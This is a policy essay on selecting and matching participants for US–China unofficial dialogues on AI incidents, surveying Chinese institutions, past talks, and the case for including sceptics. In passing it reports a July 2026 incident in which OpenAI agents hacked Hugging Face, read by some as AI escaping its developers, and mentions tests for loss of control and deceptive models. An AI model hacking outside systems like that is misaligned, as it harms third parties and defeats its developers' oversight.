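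So an American company was asking China to help slow AI down and Washington to keep China behind. The call "did not go over well in China", NPR reported. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The newspaper later argued in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the companies wanted to protect their market dominance, since they were still buying computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

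Chinese officials acknowledged the dangers of AI. That same weekend, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). At a later forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, argued that "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted mandatory incident reporting and an agreement between the two countries on which incidents to report, but he objected to powerful people with vested interests setting the pace of AI. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported both men's remarks.

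The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because a company that is ahead has more to gain from a freeze than one trying to catch up. But Altman wrote that slowing OpenAI's own work had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, market dominance can't be the whole explanation. A dialogue about incidents doesn't have to settle the question, and Gong's remarks suggest that incidents are a much better subject for company staff than the pace of development.

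Chinese participants will probably ask an Anthropic employee about the essay early on, so the convener should find out beforehand whether the employee is free to disagree with it. A researcher who can say "I work on monitoring, and I don't decide our position on chips" will have an easier time than a policy staffer who helped draft that position.

Self-interest can also affect the details of a proposal. Company staff might favour a definition of "incident" that leaves out models they haven't released, or testing rules that smaller competitors can't afford. They may sincerely believe these are the best rules. It helps to invite people from at least two competing companies and an independent researcher who can check their claims. All participants should tell the others about any shares they own in AI companies.

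### Four ways to use company staff

A company employee can attend the whole dialogue as a full participant. This makes sense when the purpose is to change what companies do, because the employee can explain early on why an idea won't work and can bring the final version back to the company. It also gives the employee time to earn the other side's trust. But the employer has to approve the whole agenda, and the other participants may treat everything the employee says as company policy.

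Attending a single technical session is easier to arrange than attending the whole dialogue. A researcher might spend a morning explaining how a company notices that something has gone wrong and who decides whether to tell the government, then leave before the group turns to policy. The company has less to approve, and nobody can accuse it of writing the recommendations. But the researcher misses the dinners, where people tend to be most candid, and can't object that afternoon if the group drafts a reporting rule that no company could follow. The convener can arrange a call with the researcher the next morning to check the draft.

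Written input suits questions meant for many companies. A convener could describe ten hypothetical incidents and ask companies in both countries which ones they would report, to whom and how soon. The companies' lawyers can check the answers, and companies whose staff can't travel can still reply. However, the answers will be cautious, and the convener can't question the companies in person about what they left out.

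A former employee does not need the company's permission to take part and can criticise it openly. Confidentiality agreements may still apply, and some former employees own shares in the company or hold a grudge against it. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could describe how the company handled incidents then, but would not know what it changed after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

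For a dialogue in late 2026 on AI incidents, a convener might therefore invite as full participants one or two people who left American companies within the past year. Current researchers could join for a morning, and Chinese and American companies could answer the ten questions in writing before anyone travels.

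## Matching American and Chinese participants

A former OpenAI researcher who joins a dialogue on AI incidents will get little out of it if all the Chinese participants are scholars of nuclear strategy. The researcher needs a counterpart, the person on the other side whose role, knowledge and access best match their own.

Job titles are a poor guide for matching American and Chinese participants. A convener might seat a senior fellow from a Washington think tank opposite a senior fellow from the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) in Beijing. CIIS belongs to China's foreign ministry, and its fellow will probably write a report for the ministry after the meeting. The American may not have spoken to anyone at the State Department since the last change of president. The two can have a good conversation, but if the convener wants both to brief their governments, only the Chinese fellow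 is likely to manage it.

Many Chinese think tanks, universities and laboratories answer to a ministry, a city government or the Communist Party, while most American ones answer to trustees and donors. A tie to the state gives an institute's staff a government or party office to send reports to, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone senior will read them.

A job title can also hide how well connected someone is. The participant list in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) describes Dennis Blair, who led the American delegation, as a visiting professor at the University of North Carolina. He is also a retired admiral and was President Obama's first Director of National Intelligence.

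### The main Chinese institutions

An American convener is likely to come across the eight institutions below. The matches in the last column are approximate, because few of these institutions have a true American equivalent.

| Institution | Answers to | What its people know | Nearest American counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua University, which is under the Ministry of Education | US–China relations, AI and security, unofficial dialogues | A think-tank centre such as Brookings' China Center |
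| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security, by most outside accounts | Assessments of foreign countries and security risks | A former analyst from the National Intelligence Council |
| China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy and the ministry's thinking | A former State Department policy planner |
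| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council, China's cabinet | Economics, law and international politics | A university scholar in the same field |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Testing AI models, technical standards | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | The central and city governments, which fund it | Building and studying advanced models | A nonprofit laboratory such as the Allen Institute for AI |
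| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government backers | Safety research, testing AI models | An independent testing group such as METR |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Unclear, though it has government support | Representing China abroad, plus whatever its members know | None as a body; match its members one by one |

CICIR's link to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, will worry some American employers, and the convener should mention it to participants before they accept. CICIR's analysts may still be useful. In May 2026 they published an essay warning that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble, and aisafetychina noted that the essay cited the *International AI Safety Report* and Anthropic's Mythos model. They evidently follow the technical literature, but they may not be able to run a test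 themselves.

The best guide for technical subjects is IAPS's report *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which looked for Chinese institutions doing the same work as the British and American government AI safety institutes. It recommends CAICT for discussing how to test models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Shanghai laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. An engineer there and a Western tester could therefore compare results without first explaining their tools to each other.

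The rows of the table overlap. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists eight member institutions of CnAISDA, including BAAI, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a retired diplomat, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, and Wei Kai of CAICT. An invitation addressed only to "CnAISDA" could bring any of these people, and only one or two would suit a particular discussion. A convener who invites one person from each member institution may get colleagues who have already agreed on what to say.

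The table omits two important bodies, the Cyberspace Administration of China and TC260, a committee that writes technical standards, because they are part of the state and their staff would attend as officials. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, calls the Cyberspace Administration "the regulator" because it has written and enforced most of China's binding rules on AI. He places TC260 under it, while IAPS describes TC260 as part of the national standards body. Both may be right, since the committee could formally belong to the standards body while the Cyberspace Administration directs its work. A convener who wanted to know who approves a draft standard would have to ask someone who has worked on one.

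### Matching by function

Matching participants is easier once the convener has listed what each side must be able to explain or do. In a dialogue on AI incidents, each side might need someone who has tested a model for dangerous behaviour, someone who knows which office would receive a report, and someone who can brief the official negotiators. The convener can then look for one or two people for each job.

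For testing, an engineer from Shanghai AI Laboratory and one from an American testing group are a natural pair. Matching the people who know the reporting rules is harder. A Chinese specialist on the Cyberspace Administration's rules has no exact American counterpart, because the United States has no federal AI regulator. A former Commerce Department official and a lawyer who has advised an AI company might together have comparable knowledge.

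Who should brief the negotiators depends on who is negotiating, and the negotiators have changed since 2024. Diplomats and national security officials ran the official talks that year. By the New York talks of September 2026, economic officials had taken over, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined Bessent and He Lifeng, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on the new incident channel in those meetings. Someone with friends at the Treasury might now be more useful than someone with friends at the State Department, and a Chinese scholar who advises the commerce ministry more useful than one from CIIS.

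The usual participants in AI dialogues are badly suited to this. Xu and Sun (2024) wrote in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI had worked in foreign policy or the military, and that few came from industry or knew the technology well. They worried that such groups would concentrate on geopolitics and neglect technical problems that scientists could solve. These groups may also lack anyone who knows the economic officials now in charge. Organizers could sensibly look for people who do in Track II dialogues on trade and economics, such as the one CSIS runs.

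People who do the same job may still want to talk about different things. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported on several expert discussions on AI that its author attended in the spring of 2024. The Americans mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most of the Chinese experts cared more about American export controls and China's right to develop AI, and some thought China had already overtaken the United States in regulating it. A convener can learn what candidates want to discuss by asking each of them which two questions they would most like the other side to answer.

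### The official talks in Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and they chose different kinds of officials to lead their delegations. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names the American leaders as Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

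| | American delegation | Chinese delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' field | Technology and national security | Relations with North America and Oceania |
| Bodies represented | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign ministry, science ministry, industry ministry, state planning commission, Cyberspace Administration, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |

The arms control department of China's foreign ministry normally handles international negotiations on AI, but it did not lead this meeting. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States, whereas the Americans had come for a specialist discussion of AI risks. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. They agreed on little beyond the need for global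 governance and further talks.

Yet the Chinese delegation included people who knew about AI, from the regulator and the industry ministry, and was arguably better equipped in that respect than the American one. Rank doesn't explain the poor result either. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss AI risk* (2024) described the leaders of the American delegation as "mid-tier officials", but American officials had said beforehand that they expected no binding commitments.

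Ryan Hass, the former official who interviewed Edelman for Brookings, called the talks "shambolic". He blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. If he is right, better-matched delegations might still have failed. But the Americans might have discovered that the two governments were preparing for different meetings if they had asked a month earlier why the North America department was in charge. A convener of unofficial talks can likewise ask why a particular person has been proposed to lead a delegation.

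### The digital economy dialogue of October 2025

Most unofficial dialogues on AI keep their participants secret, so the list from the National Committee's digital economy dialogue is unusually useful. The committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, held the eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. It covered semiconductors, AI, mobile networks and the prospects for official talks. The list has 16 Chinese participants and 8 Americans.

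| Classified by | Group | Chinese | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main employer | Universities and research institutes | 10 | 2 |
| | Industry associations | 3 | 1 |
| | Companies, investors and consultancies | 3 | 4 |
| | Nonprofit convener | 0 | 1 |
| Rank | Heads of an organisation, school or research centre | 9 | 2 |
| | Deputy heads, vice-presidents, partners and association secretaries | 3 | 3 |
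| | Professors, fellows, advisers and board members | 4 | 3 |

Several people hold more than one post, so someone else might classify one or two of them differently. But the delegations clearly differed in makeup as well as size. The Chinese side was mostly academic, while half of the Americans came from business. More than half of the Chinese participants held leadership posts, compared with a quarter of the Americans, though Blair's example shows that this difference in rank may mean little.

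The two sides look better matched when compared by knowledge. Graham Webster of Stanford and Paul Triolo, a consultant, both specialise in Chinese technology policy and could talk to Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua about AI governance. Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, had rough counterparts in the Chinese electronics and semiconductor associations. But Cai Yimao, dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, seems to have had no American chip engineer to talk to.

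Nobody on the list is from a frontier AI company in either country, and none of the Americans is described there as an AI researcher. The participants seem to have noticed this gap, because in their joint statement they ask for AI companies to join future dialogues and for more technical experts on government delegations. They also propose a separate high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and AI safety experts on loss of control.

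That makes the 24 people on the list well suited to discussing trade and regulation. If they had tried to agree on a test for whether a model could escape human control, most would have had to rely on someone else's judgement.

### The exchange in Thailand

While American and Chinese officials were meeting in Geneva in May 2024, a smaller unofficial group was preparing to discuss military AI in Thailand. Jack Shanahan and another retired American official, who asked for anonymity, described the group's talks in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. The group began discussing AI around 2018. It first worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then on how to test military AI systems.

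The American participants were well suited to the dialogue. Shanahan had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, so he knew the technology and the people responsible for it. Before the trip, the American team met Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and planned to meet them again afterwards.

In one exercise, an AI weapon belonging to an imaginary country accidentally killed another country's pilot. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two countries had already agreed on how to test such weapons and investigate failures. According to the anonymous official, this persuaded the Chinese participants to move from general principles to details. A group of diplomats with no experience of weapons might have taken much longer to do so.

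Much less is known about the Chinese participants. DefenseScoop names none of them, and the anonymous official only hoped that they reported back to their government as the Americans did. The official also assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind. But an intelligence report on what the Americans said is much less useful than a respected Chinese general telling a colleague that an American idea is worth adopting.

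The group's next subject was to be the use of generative AI to design chemical and biological weapons. A retired air force general and a Chinese specialist on drones would no longer be the right pair for that subject. The convener would need people who understand biology, and perhaps new contacts in both governments.

One anonymous participant believed that without Track II dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. That may be right, but the participant was judging work they had taken part in. DefenseScoop's interviews were before the Thailand meeting, and the article does not report whether the group finished the testing standards it had hoped to complete there.

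### Checking whether someone has access

People in both countries have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since it gets them invited to meetings. Conveners also have a reason to believe them.

CnAISDA shows how hard it can be to judge such claims from outside. When it started, it claimed government backing. Chinese state media covered it extensively, but no government representative had publicly endorsed it, as Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out. DigiChina found that its website appeared only in English and had many broken links, which suggested that CnAISDA was meant mainly for foreigners. CnAISDA also left out the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which has a similar name and purpose, so a foreigner could easily have mistaken one for the other.

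An official later confirmed the claim. A convener who wanted someone to explain China's position abroad could therefore have relied on CnAISDA, but had much less reason to expect it to change a rule in China, where it had shown little influence.

A convener can test how well connected individual candidates are by asking them a question about their own government. Two months before the meeting, the convener might ask a Chinese candidate which office would receive a warning from Washington about an AI incident. A well-connected person might name the office, or reply a week later that nobody has decided. Someone who immediately replies with a paragraph about the importance of cooperation probably hasn't asked anyone. The test can mislead, because a candidate may know the answer but not be free to give it, so it works best with questions whose answers aren't secret. American candidates should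 get the same kind of question about Washington.

It also helps to ask people from earlier dialogues what a candidate told them about government policy and whether it turned out to be right. A single correct prediction is weak evidence that the candidate has access to officials. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of CASS publicly called for official AI talks to resume, and four months later the two presidents agreed to hold them. Zhao may have had inside information, but many people without any access also wanted the talks to resume.

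### Numbers, seniority and language

Delegations don't have to be exactly the same size. The host country can usually send more people because they don't have to travel, which may be why there were 16 Chinese participants and 8 Americans in Beijing. The larger side can't outvote the smaller one, because nobody votes in these meetings, but it can bring a specialist for every subject. With eight people covering chips, AI and mobile networks, an American would sometimes have had to guess at the answer to a specialist's question outside their own field. The convener can give the two sides equal speaking time and ask the larger one to seat only its relevant specialists for each session.

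Seniority matters most for the leaders. If a former minister leads the Chinese side and a 32-year-old analyst leads the American one, the Chinese may conclude that the Americans aren't taking the meeting seriously, even if the analyst knows more about AI than anyone else present. Organizers can mostly avoid this problem by choosing two leaders of similar standing. They can then choose the other participants, including the analyst, for their knowledge of the subject.

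Translation caused trouble in both dialogues. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security". Participants in Beijing explained that it does not correspond exactly to what Americans call "AI security", which mostly concerns weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. In the military dialogue, the Americans said "system" where the Chinese said "platform". Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both had written down their definitions. A convener could save time by asking each side to define ten important terms in both languages before the meeting.

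Holding the meeting in English without interpreters is cheaper, but it limits the Chinese participants to people who speak English well. They tend to be the ones who already deal with foreigners, and the engineer who runs safety tests at CAICT may not be among them. For a technical session, a good interpreter who knows the vocabulary of machine learning is worth the cost and the extra time.

### Who chooses each side's participants

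The National Committee and the Green Fund presumably each chose their own delegation in Beijing. The fund's chairman, Xu Lin, led the Chinese delegation, and the committee's president, Stephen Orlins, was part of the American one. Three of the 16 Chinese participants had posts at the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce, which may reflect the contacts of whoever drew up the list.

A local partner knows which scholars have influence at home and which only have a good reputation abroad. But the partner may prefer friends, or people who won't cause embarrassment. An American convener who chose the Chinese participants without one would probably do worse, because the candidates most visible to the convener would be those who speak at international conferences.

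The two conveners can first agree on the functions, and then each can fill its own seats. Each could also ask for one or two people on the other side by name. If the Chinese partner turns down a particular engineer from Shanghai AI Laboratory, the American convener can still ask for someone else who does the same work.

### Participants from other countries

The participants in Beijing recommended inviting countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discussions of extreme AI risks. Outsiders can ask naive or awkward questions that an American or Chinese participant might not want to raise. A Singaporean engineer, for example, could ask both sides why neither has said what it would count as an incident, and neither would take the question as an accusation.

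Many Chinese experts also object in principle to leaving other countries out. Aisafetychina reported that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued in May 2026 that AI governance must include the Global South and not become a closed club of a few technological powers. Geopolitechs found a similar preference for discussions under the United Nations.

So the choice of country matters. A Chinese participant may see a Briton and a Canadian as two more Americans, since both countries are American allies. Singapore has close relations with both powers. A researcher from Brazil or Kenya might do more to meet Cai's objection, if they also know the subject.

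Third-country participants are hardest to justify when the discussion concerns something only the two governments can do. A Canadian cannot explain whether the US Treasury would pass on a warning from an AI company, and would take a seat from an American who could. Each additional country also gives participants another government to worry about when deciding how frankly to speak. For a dialogue on the US–China incident channel, one or two outsiders are probably enough, perhaps as chair and technical adviser. A dialogue on how to test models can include more, because a good test works the same way in any country.

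A third country can also help by hosting. Ballbach (2020), in *Socialization on a Second Track?*, studied unofficial meetings with North Koreans in European cities. The parties accepted European governments as hosts because those governments had little influence over security in Korea. But some European governments disliked any contact with North Korea, and in a few cases they refused visas to North Korean participants.

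### North Korea, where nearly everyone is an official

The North Korean meetings are also the most extreme example of mismatched participants. The North Koreans came from the foreign ministry or bodies attached to it, chiefly the Institute for Disarmament and Peace. They met academics, former officials and sometimes serving officials speaking in a private capacity. At a meeting in Finland, for example, a deputy director-general of North Korea's foreign ministry met former American and South Korean officials and scholars. Ballbach writes that only the North Koreans officially represented their country.

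North Korean delegates rarely said anything new in formal sessions. At the conferences of CSCAP, the Asia-Pacific security network, they only repeated their government's position on nuclear weapons, but the meetings gave the other participants direct contact with Pyongyang. In May 2017, North Korea and the new Trump administration held their first talks at an unofficial meeting in Oslo. Ballbach, who has helped organise such dialogues, credits those talks with opening the way to the release of Otto Warmbier, an American student held in North Korea.

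Foreign ministry staff were much less useful for technical subjects. Experts had long wanted quiet discussions on how North Korea keeps its nuclear weapons safe and who controls them. Organisers could rarely get access to North Koreans outside the foreign ministry, and the diplomats who came were probably the wrong people to ask. Unofficial talks with Iran, by contrast, covered technical details of a possible nuclear agreement.

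China is far more open than North Korea. Its universities and laboratories employ people who can explain how they test models, and Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogues sometimes disagreed with one another in front of Americans. But a convener whose only Chinese partner is a foreign policy institute can still end up with a small version of the North Korean problem, with half a dozen articulate diplomats and nobody who has tested a model. The convener can ask for a specific role, such as "someone who runs safety evaluations at CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory", much more easily before agreeing on a date than after the partner has sent its list of participants.

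## Including people who distrust the other side

A convener can fill every role on both sides and still gather two dozen people who already agreed that the United States and China should cooperate on AI. This can happen unintentionally, because people who favor talking to the other country are easier to recruit at almost every stage.

Suppose an American convener invites 12 people who favour talks with China and 12 who think Chinese promises are worthless. Nine supporters accept, but only three doubters do, because the rest see no point in spending a week in Shanghai listening to promises they won't believe. Before the next round, the convener asks each participant to recommend one more person, and they all suggest friends who share their views. If the friends accept at the same rates, about seven more supporters and perhaps one more doubter will join. The group will then have about 16 supporters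 and four doubters, even though the convener first invited equal numbers and never rejected anyone for their opinions.

Sympathetic guests are also easier to host because they are less likely to start a quarrel or attack the meeting in a newspaper afterwards. The other government prefers them too. A Beijing institute, for example, can more easily defend inviting an American who has called chip export controls a mistake than one who wants them tightened.

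### The "usual suspects"

In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) listed 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian projects from 1992 to 2004 and questioned 39 people who ran such projects, either in interviews or at two workshops. Nearly half worried about the "usual suspects", people who attended repeatedly and had mostly favoured peacebuilding before they came. Several thought that unofficial talks would have a wider effect only if organisers brought in new political figures or people with more extreme politics.

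*Reflecting on the Two Decades of Bridging the Divide* (Çuhadar and Gültekin Punsmann, 2012) classified 64 Turkish–Armenian projects and drew on interviews with about 25 organisers. Most projects reached people who were already convinced that relations should improve. Academic conferences kept inviting the same academics, and the many youth projects included hardly anyone from nationalist youth organisations. Most of the projects were for students, artists and activists, so they are only a rough guide to a dialogue among policy experts. But the paper's advice for elite meetings applies directly to AI dialogues. Organisers should look for people who matter to policy at the time, rather than those who are easiest to recruit.

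Some people volunteer despite having doubts about the other side. *Social Cohesion Activities and Attitude Change in Cyprus* measured the attitudes of 55 people before and after two camps for Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and some arrived with reservations about the other community. Policy dialogues probably put off more doubters, because a summer camp is a small commitment, while a congressional aide who meets Chinese experts may have to explain it to an employer.

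### What an agreeable group gets wrong

Participants who all favor cooperation might agree in an afternoon that each government should warn the other about AI incidents within 24 hours. A participant who distrusted China would soon ask whether Beijing could send a false warning to see how American agencies reacted. A Chinese participant who distrusted the United States might ask whether Washington would use each report to work out what Chinese laboratories could do. If nobody raises these objections in the meeting, officials will raise them a month later, when the participants are no longer together to answer them.

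An official in Washington who is suspicious of the dialogue will look at the participants' names first and may read no further. If all the Americans have spent years arguing for closer ties with China, the official learns nothing new from their support for another agreement with China.

Agreement at home also matters after officials have taken up an idea. Analysts still disagree about why the Oslo peace process collapsed, but one explanation that Çuhadar and Dayton list is that leaders could not manage their own hardliners. A dialogue in which hardliners have never spoken can't help leaders much with this problem.

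### What Kaye found in the Middle East and South Asia

Dalia Dassa Kaye interviewed participants and officials for *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005), a study of unofficial security talks in two regions where distrust is deep. Kaye describes two ways to choose participants badly. Some dialogues fill with ideological people who see no value in cooperation and come only to repeat well-known positions. Many of these are officials who fear trouble at home if they say anything else. In other dialogues, Kaye writes, "the converted are essentially talking to the converted", because the talks attract open-minded academics and think-tank staff who have little influence and don't represent mainstream opinion in their own countries.

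Kaye recommends finding people who will explain their own country's fears and listen to the other side's. Together, they should represent a broad range of opinion at home, including political parties and opposition groups that seem hostile to conflict resolution.

One of Kaye's cases shows why including such people can help. An Israeli with ties to the right-wing Likud party got to know Jordanians through unofficial talks and used those contacts to arrange for Benjamin Netanyahu, who was not yet prime minister, to meet Jordanian officials, including Crown Prince Hassan. A dialogue made up only of Netanyahu's opponents could hardly have arranged these meetings. Kaye does not claim that the meetings changed Netanyahu's policies, and says that direct influence of any kind was rare.

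South Asian organisers went further in widening participation, bringing in parliamentarians, women and young people. A regional summer school taught arms control to young strategists, journalists and officials. In the later book *Talking to the Enemy*, Kaye judged the South Asian dialogues somewhat more effective than the Middle Eastern ones. Wider participation may not explain the difference, because official Arab–Israeli talks had also stalled, and Kaye thinks this held back the unofficial ones.

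Meeting the other side does not always reduce distrust. One Israeli told Kaye that an encounter with a Syrian had convinced him the gap between their countries was unbridgeable. Another began to doubt the value of such meetings after a heated exchange with an Egyptian about nuclear weapons. But an Israeli academic who met Iranians thought their fear of an Israeli attack sounded genuine. All three learned something about the other side that a government might have found useful. A convener who counts only warmer feelings as success will be tempted to invite people who already feel warmly toward the other side.

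### Influence still needs a route into government

Inviting a hawk with friends in the Senate does not guarantee that senators will hear about the dialogue. Çuhadar and Dayton found that organisers most often tried to influence officials by choosing the "right" participants, yet most had only a vague idea of what those participants would do afterwards. One organiser wanted only members of the elite, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third relied on journalists, but nobody had tested which of them was right.

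In *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009), Esra Çuhadar examines what reached the official negotiations from four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. She reports that an initiative affected the outcome only once, when the organisers had worked effectively to pass on their ideas, the negotiators were open to outside information, and political leaders were willing to act. She counts it as a barrier when one side's people and ideas moved into the negotiations more than the other's did. So an American hawk who can brief a Senate committee should ideally have a Chinese counterpart who can reach similarly suspicious people in Beijing.

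Neither study compared dialogues with more doubters to dialogues with fewer. Four cases are too few for such a comparison, and the organisers in the larger study mostly described what they believed. The argument for inviting doubters therefore rests on practitioners' experience and on common sense about what a one-sided group will miss.

### The argument for keeping opponents out

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who will engage constructively, and someone who thinks the meeting is a mistake may not do so. One such participant can take up both days of a two-day meeting by answering every proposal with a speech about Taiwan or American hegemony, and the others will soon stop making proposals.

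An opponent can also do damage after a meeting. Kaye reports that leaks to the media have ended some talks in the Middle East and endangered participants' careers. Guest and colleagues worry that outsiders may think participants in AI dialogues are dealing improperly with an adversary, and that officials may suspect them of conducting their own foreign policy. A hostile participant could create that impression by telling a journalist about a dinner the participants shared.

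A subtler danger is particular to AI. Guest and colleagues warn that participants who spend the meeting discussing who is ahead may go home keener to race and less interested in safety. People who see AI mainly as a contest between the two countries are likely to steer the discussion that way.

The risk that someone will lecture the other side or leak the discussion is a good reason to exclude that person. It is a weaker reason to exclude everyone who distrusts the other government, because supporters of the dialogue can also lecture, and can leak out of vanity or enthusiasm. The convener needs to know how a person behaves in private meetings, which their opinion of Beijing or Washington predicts poorly.

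### Distrust and refusal to listen

A person can have a low opinion of another government and still work out which agreements with it would be worth having. In Kaye's account of France and Germany after the Second World War, French leaders decided that cooperation, especially through shared institutions, was in France's interest, and friendlier feelings came decades later.

Distrustful people may even be better at some of the work. Someone who expects China to cheat will want to know how the United States would find out, what it would lose in the meantime and how it could withdraw. An AI agreement needs to answer all of these questions.

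A convener can use a few questions in a private conversation to tell a useful sceptic from someone who won't listen:

- **What could the other government do that would change your mind about one thing?** "They could tell us about an incident before we found it ourselves" is a promising answer. "Nothing" is not.
- **What is the other side's best argument?** A good candidate can put it in words that the other side would recognise. A poor one gives a feeble version and then refutes it.
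- **Is there any agreement you would support even if you expected them to cheat?** A hawk might accept a warning channel because a false warning would cost little to check.
- **What would make you drop your own favourite proposal?** Someone who can't answer this probably wants an audience.
- **If you heard something in the meeting that would help you win a public argument, what would you do with it?** The convener should check the answer with people who have been in private meetings with the candidate.

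Conveners should ask supporters of dialogue the same questions they ask hawks. An American who trusts Chinese intentions and can't imagine any evidence that would change their mind is as poor a listener as an equally inflexible hawk. Clever candidates can guess what the convener wants to hear, so conveners should give more weight to how candidates behaved at earlier meetings than to their answers.

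### American hawks and restrainers

American hawks on China generally want to keep Chinese AI developers behind and see little value in Beijing's assurances. Both parties have such hawks, and any agreement will have to survive their criticism. A dialogue on AI incidents might benefit from including a hawkish former congressional aide who worked on export controls. The aide could explain which kinds of notification Congress would consider harmless and which it would see as giving China a list of American weaknesses.

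Restrainers think the United States has too many military commitments abroad and should avoid needless confrontation. They are usually happier than hawks to meet Chinese experts, so a convener who wants political variety may invite several restrainers and think the group is varied enough. But restrainers can miss the same problems as other supporters of talks. They are most useful alongside hawks, because the two groups will disagree about what the United States should offer.

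It is worth letting the Chinese participants see the Americans disagree. In the nuclear dialogue, Americans watched Chinese participants argue with one another and learned which questions Beijing had not settled. Chinese participants could learn as much from watching an American hawk and an advocate of restraint argue about whether Washington should share the results of its own investigation into an incident. If the Americans agree on their answers beforehand, the Chinese participants will hear only the compromise.

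### Chinese experts who doubt American motives

Many Chinese experts suspect that talk of AI safety is a way to slow China down while American companies keep building. That suspicion came up quickly in the row over Anthropic's call for a slowdown. An American convener may still see little of it in a dialogue, because the Chinese scholars who travel most and speak the best English have learned to disagree politely with Americans.

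A blunter participant might be an economist who thinks export controls make any safety agreement dishonest, or an engineer at a company that has lost access to advanced chips. Either could tell the Americans what the United States would have to do before Chinese companies believed a warning from Washington. That would be much more useful than a complaint about chips alone, which the Americans have heard many times. The convener could ask the engineer which incidents China would still have an interest in reporting if export controls stayed as they are.

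The American convener can't choose a Chinese critic of the dialogue directly, partly because Chinese participants usually need permission to attend. But the convener can ask the Chinese partner for "someone who thinks this channel is a bad idea" and promise to bring an American of the same opinion. A partner who is reluctant to send a critic alone may agree to an exchange. The exchange also keeps American hawks from interrogating a Chinese delegation that expected a friendly meeting.

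### People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe

Guest and colleagues wrote with dialogues about catastrophic risks from AI that escapes human control in mind. Someone who thinks such risks are far-fetched may seem out of place in these dialogues, and often is in technical work on detecting deceptive models, because participants can't spend their time debating whether the problem exists.

People who doubt that AI could escape human control are much more useful when the subject is policy. The officials who answer a warning from the other country may share those doubts, and the arrangement has to work with them too. One participant might see the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 as an early sign of AI escaping its developers, and another might see it as a security failure with ordinary remedies. If both think the developer should have told its government within a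 day, they can write a reporting rule that doesn't depend on who is right. A group without doubters might write "loss of control" into the rule, and a sceptical official could then decide that such an incident didn't count.

The sceptic must be willing to discuss what governments should do in a serious incident, however unlikely they think one is. Inviting sceptics from both countries also helps. Otherwise Chinese participants may conclude that only the Americans are divided about the danger, or the other way round.

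### The charge that Beijing cultivates sympathetic foreigners

Some American hawks will refuse an invitation because they think these dialogues serve Beijing's interests. They argue, roughly, that the Chinese state decides which Chinese experts attend, so Americans hear only from people it trusts. In their view, Chinese hosts also influence which Americans come back. The hosts can arrange meetings with senior officials for those who argue for concessions at home, and stop inviting those who ask about hacking. After a few years, regular participants know that their access in Beijing depends on staying welcome, so they become more careful without being bribed, and perhaps without noticing.

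Kaye describes an Egyptian-sponsored group that brought together Egyptians, Israelis and Jordanians to discuss nuclear weapons. Israeli officials thought Egypt was using it to turn Israeli academics against their government's nuclear policy, and Israel tried to persuade the United States to stop funding it. Whatever Egypt intended, the suspicion made the group less likely to be seen as neutral.

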